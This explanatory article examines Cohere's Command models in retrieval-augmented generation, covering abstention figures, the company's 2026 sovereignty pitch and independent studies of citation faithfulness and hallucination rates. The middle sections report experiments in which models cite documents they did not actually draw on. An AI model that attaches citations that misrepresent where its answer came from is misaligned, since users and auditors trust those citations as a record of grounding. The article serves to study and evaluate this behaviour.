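Cohere's business evaluation is more relevant to abstention because some of its questions had no answer in the documents. The questions covered technical documentation and workplace policies, and some required information from several document snippets. The snippets could exceed 10,000 tokens. People wrote the reference answers. On a correctness scale from 1 to 5, Command A averaged 4.73, compared with 4.72 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.66 for GPT-4o.

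Language-model judges also assessed whether each model could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 96% | 91% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 78% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% |
| Command R7B | 86% | 76% |

This is the best evidence Cohere offered that its models decline when they should. It also shows the drawback of declining too often. An HR assistant might receive 1,000 questions, 200 of which the company's documents can't answer. At these rates, the August 2024 version of Command R+ would wrongly answer about 10 of the 200 and wrongly treat about 176 of the other 800 as unanswerable. Command A would wrongly answer about 18 and wrongly treat about 32 as unanswerable. Command A would be much more useful for most offices, although 18 unsupported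 answers could still cause trouble.

The smaller Command R7B did considerably worse, treating about a quarter of the unanswerable questions as answerable. Cohere had trained both models to cite, so a model's ability to cite is a poor guide to whether it will decline to answer.

### The pitch in 2026

By 2026 Cohere was leading with a different promise, sovereignty, which meant that a government or company could run the model on its own machines, keep its data there and avoid depending on one supplier. Cohere (2026) announced Command A+ on 20 May and described it as built for "sovereign critical infrastructure". Nick Frosst, a co-founder, wanted organisations to "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it". RAG appears once in the announcement, in a list of workloads, and citations and hallucination don't appear.

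Cohere took the same approach with its other products and its investors. It promoted *North 2*, a platform for AI agents, on security, cost and control. In its October announcement of a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars, Cohere (2026) called itself a leading provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments".

Controlling a model does not ensure that its answers are accurate. A bank that runs Command A+ on its own servers can keep customer records private, but the model can still misread them. Cohere still makes its older promise about hallucination in its developer documentation.

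## What independent tests show about cited answers

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's RAG assistant how long they have to return a coat. The model learned in training that many shops allow 30 days, so it writes "30 days" from memory and cites the shop's returns policy, which happens to give the same figure. The policy supports the statement, but the citation isn't faithful because the model didn't draw the statement from the policy.

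A customer who opens the policy isn't harmed, because the policy confirms the answer even if the model got it elsewhere. But the shop's manager may take the citation as proof that the assistant follows the policy. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, the model may keep writing "30 days" and citing the policy. The policy would no longer support the answer, and a customer who doesn't check it could miss the deadline.

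Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the model received the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. They call the coat example post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from its parameters and then finds a document that fits. The output can look exactly like a faithful citation, so to tell the two apart researchers have to change the documents and see how the model responds.

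### The experiment on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, they retrieved 30 short Wikipedia chunks, reranked them, and gave the model the top five in Cohere's four-step template.

They then took a phrase the model had cited, usually a name or other short expression, added it to the end of a document that didn't contain the claim, and ran the model again. The citations shouldn't change, because the added phrase doesn't make the document support the claim. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, citing two documents. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon text.

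They tried this with three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the statement | Of these, answers that cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Listed by the model as relevant, but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as post-rationalization in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under the most favorable conditions, counting only answers that repeated the original statement. Of all 702 attempts with relevant but uncited documents, 39% produced a citation to the altered document. The experiment didn't measure what share of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

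Another limit is that in the Nixon case, the model kept its two original citations, which may well have been faithful, and added a bad one. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory. The researchers also used only one dataset and a compressed copy of the model.

Accurate mode uses this template, so the model has already written its answer when it matches phrases against the documents to add citations. That probably makes this kind of error easier. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that systems that answer first and look for sources afterwards risk mismatches between the two. Command R+ is a milder case, because it has the documents in its input while it writes the plain answer. Nobody ran the experiment in fast mode, so it can't show whether accurate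 mode is better or worse. Cohere says the benefit of accurate mode is that citations line up more precisely with the finished text, which concerns where the citations go, not where the answer came from.

### Later experiments on other models

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a control that the original lacked: how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words. It never did so for relevant but uncited passages, so the planted words explained the whole effect. The model cited the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia datasets, and 2.9% on a set of web texts.

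The control mattered more for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. With the planted words, it did so 79% to 90% of the time, which would look terrible without the control. Wallat and colleagues avoided most of this problem by looking for citations attached to the same statement.

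Command R+ isn't necessarily four times worse than Qwen. Khan and Bhuyan allowed Qwen exactly one citation per sentence, so it had to drop its original source to cite the altered one, whereas Command R+ could add another. They also counted every claim, including those where the planted words didn't reappear in the new answer. They point out that, on a more charitable reading, a model that cites the passage once the words are in it might be clumsily following the instruction to answer from the passages.

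They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web texts. The study probably couldn't have detected a change of only a few points, but its results suggest that rewarding correct answers does little to make citations more faithful.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers came from memory by changing the facts in the passages. If every passage dates a building to 1889, for example, they might change the date to 1915 and ask again. A model that relies on memory instead of the passages will still answer 1889. Across six open models, the share of tested claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of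 the claims from memory still carried a citation.

These rates depend on how implausible the false date looks. For the largest Qwen model in the study, the share counted as unfaithful was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. Some of these answers therefore reject a document that is obviously wrong, which a user might want. In about a quarter of cases, this model responded better still, giving both the date in the passage and the one it had learned in training, and noting that the source looked mistaken.

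Abbas and colleagues also ran a standard automated checker that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. It was no better than chance at telling whether a model had drawn a claim from memory or from the passages. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. But in this test the passages no longer contained the remembered date, so a good checker, or a person who opened the source, should have caught the mismatch. The checker was apparently bad at noticing a changed number. With unaltered documents, the remembered date and the passage would agree, and even a perfect checker couldn't detect that the model had used its memory.

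van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. They used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to find the parts that change its output. They found that the model's decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and a document mention the same person or thing. This fits the Nixon example well, although it comes from a different model. Researchers have apparently not published a comparable test of Command A or Command A+.

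### Unsupported claims in summaries

Other outside tests measure whether a model sticks to its documents, without asking it for citations. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has models summarize articles using only the text provided. A separate detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means that the article doesn't support the summary.

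In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 4.5% for Command A and Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That month, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported Vectara's rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. Command A thus added unsupported material about three times as often as the two OpenAI models, which is unimpressive for a model that Cohere marketed for RAG.

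These percentages are only useful for comparing models on the same test. Vectara later replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them very long, and the rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rose above 10%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the original leaderboard and FaithJudge, a second method prompted by the limits of automatic detectors. FaithJudge uses a language model that sees examples annotated for errors. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a rate of 15.85% for a version of GPT-4o, about ten times its rate on Vectara's old test. The twelve models shown on the poster range from 6.26% to 20.74%, and none is Cohere's.

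### Command A+ and abstention

Cohere's best independent result on hallucination comes from a test that gave the model no documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (20 May 2026) that Command A+ had a non-hallucination rate of 86%, the highest of any model at the time by about three points. Command A+ had an accuracy of 9% and an overall score of −4.

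The test is AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that models get no context or tools, and that the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The two main measures are:

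$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus this figure. Command A+ has a non-hallucination rate of 86%, so its hallucination rate is 14%.

Out of 100 questions, Command A+ gets 9 right and about 13 wrong (14% of the 91 it doesn't get right), so its score is 9 − 13 = −4. On the remaining 78 or so, it declines or gives a partially correct answer.

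Leaving aside partially correct answers, Command A+ was wrong in about 13 of the 22 cases where it committed to an answer, so "86% non-hallucination" does not mean that 86% of its answers were true. It avoided more errors mainly by answering less often. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Artificial Analysis presents as a similar kind of model, had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate in Jackson and colleagues' original results. That works out to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, so Command A+ had lower accuracy but made fewer mistakes.

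A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat Command A+. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they first tested. In an extreme case, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

Command A+ has since lost its lead. Its hallucination rate is still 14% on Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which launched in October, but it now ranks third behind two Gemini 4 models. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rate of 11% and the top overall score of 54. By the formulas above, it must answer about 59% of the questions correctly, so low hallucination rates are no longer limited to models with low accuracy.

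The result for Command A+ is good evidence that the model abstains, but it doesn't measure what retrieval or citations contribute, because the test uses neither. A model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact may also decline when a search finds nothing useful, but checking that requires a test with documents. Cohere's own figures for unanswerable questions are closer to such a test, though they cover the earlier Command A.

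### Do readers check?

Finished products that use retrieval also make errors. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, not Cohere. These tools answer lawyers' questions from legal databases and cite cases. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. The products have changed since then, but the same two problems, unsupported claims and misleading citations, appear in the later experiments.

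A lawyer who looked up every cited case could catch many of these errors, but most people probably don't check that carefully. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Many of those searches were presumably casual, and someone preparing a payroll or a court filing has much more reason to check the sources.

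Human checkers also have limits. Abbas and colleagues asked three annotators to read 120 answers beside the passages and judge whether each disputed fact came from the passages or from the model's memory. Any two annotators agreed only 75% to 81% of the time. They often attributed a false date to the model's memory when the model had copied it from the passages. The crowd workers in the SIDE study had similar trouble agreeing.

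Post-rationalization does little to reduce the value of citations for checking answers, as long as the reader opens the source and reads more than the matching words. But it makes citations less reliable as a record of how the model produced an answer, and a citation that nobody opens may only make a wrong answer more convincing. A company that relies on Cohere's citations for tax or employment questions would do better to assign someone to check them than to leave the checking to whoever asked the question. It could also repeat the substitution test on its own files by changing a figure in a test copy of a policy and seeing whether the answer changes too.
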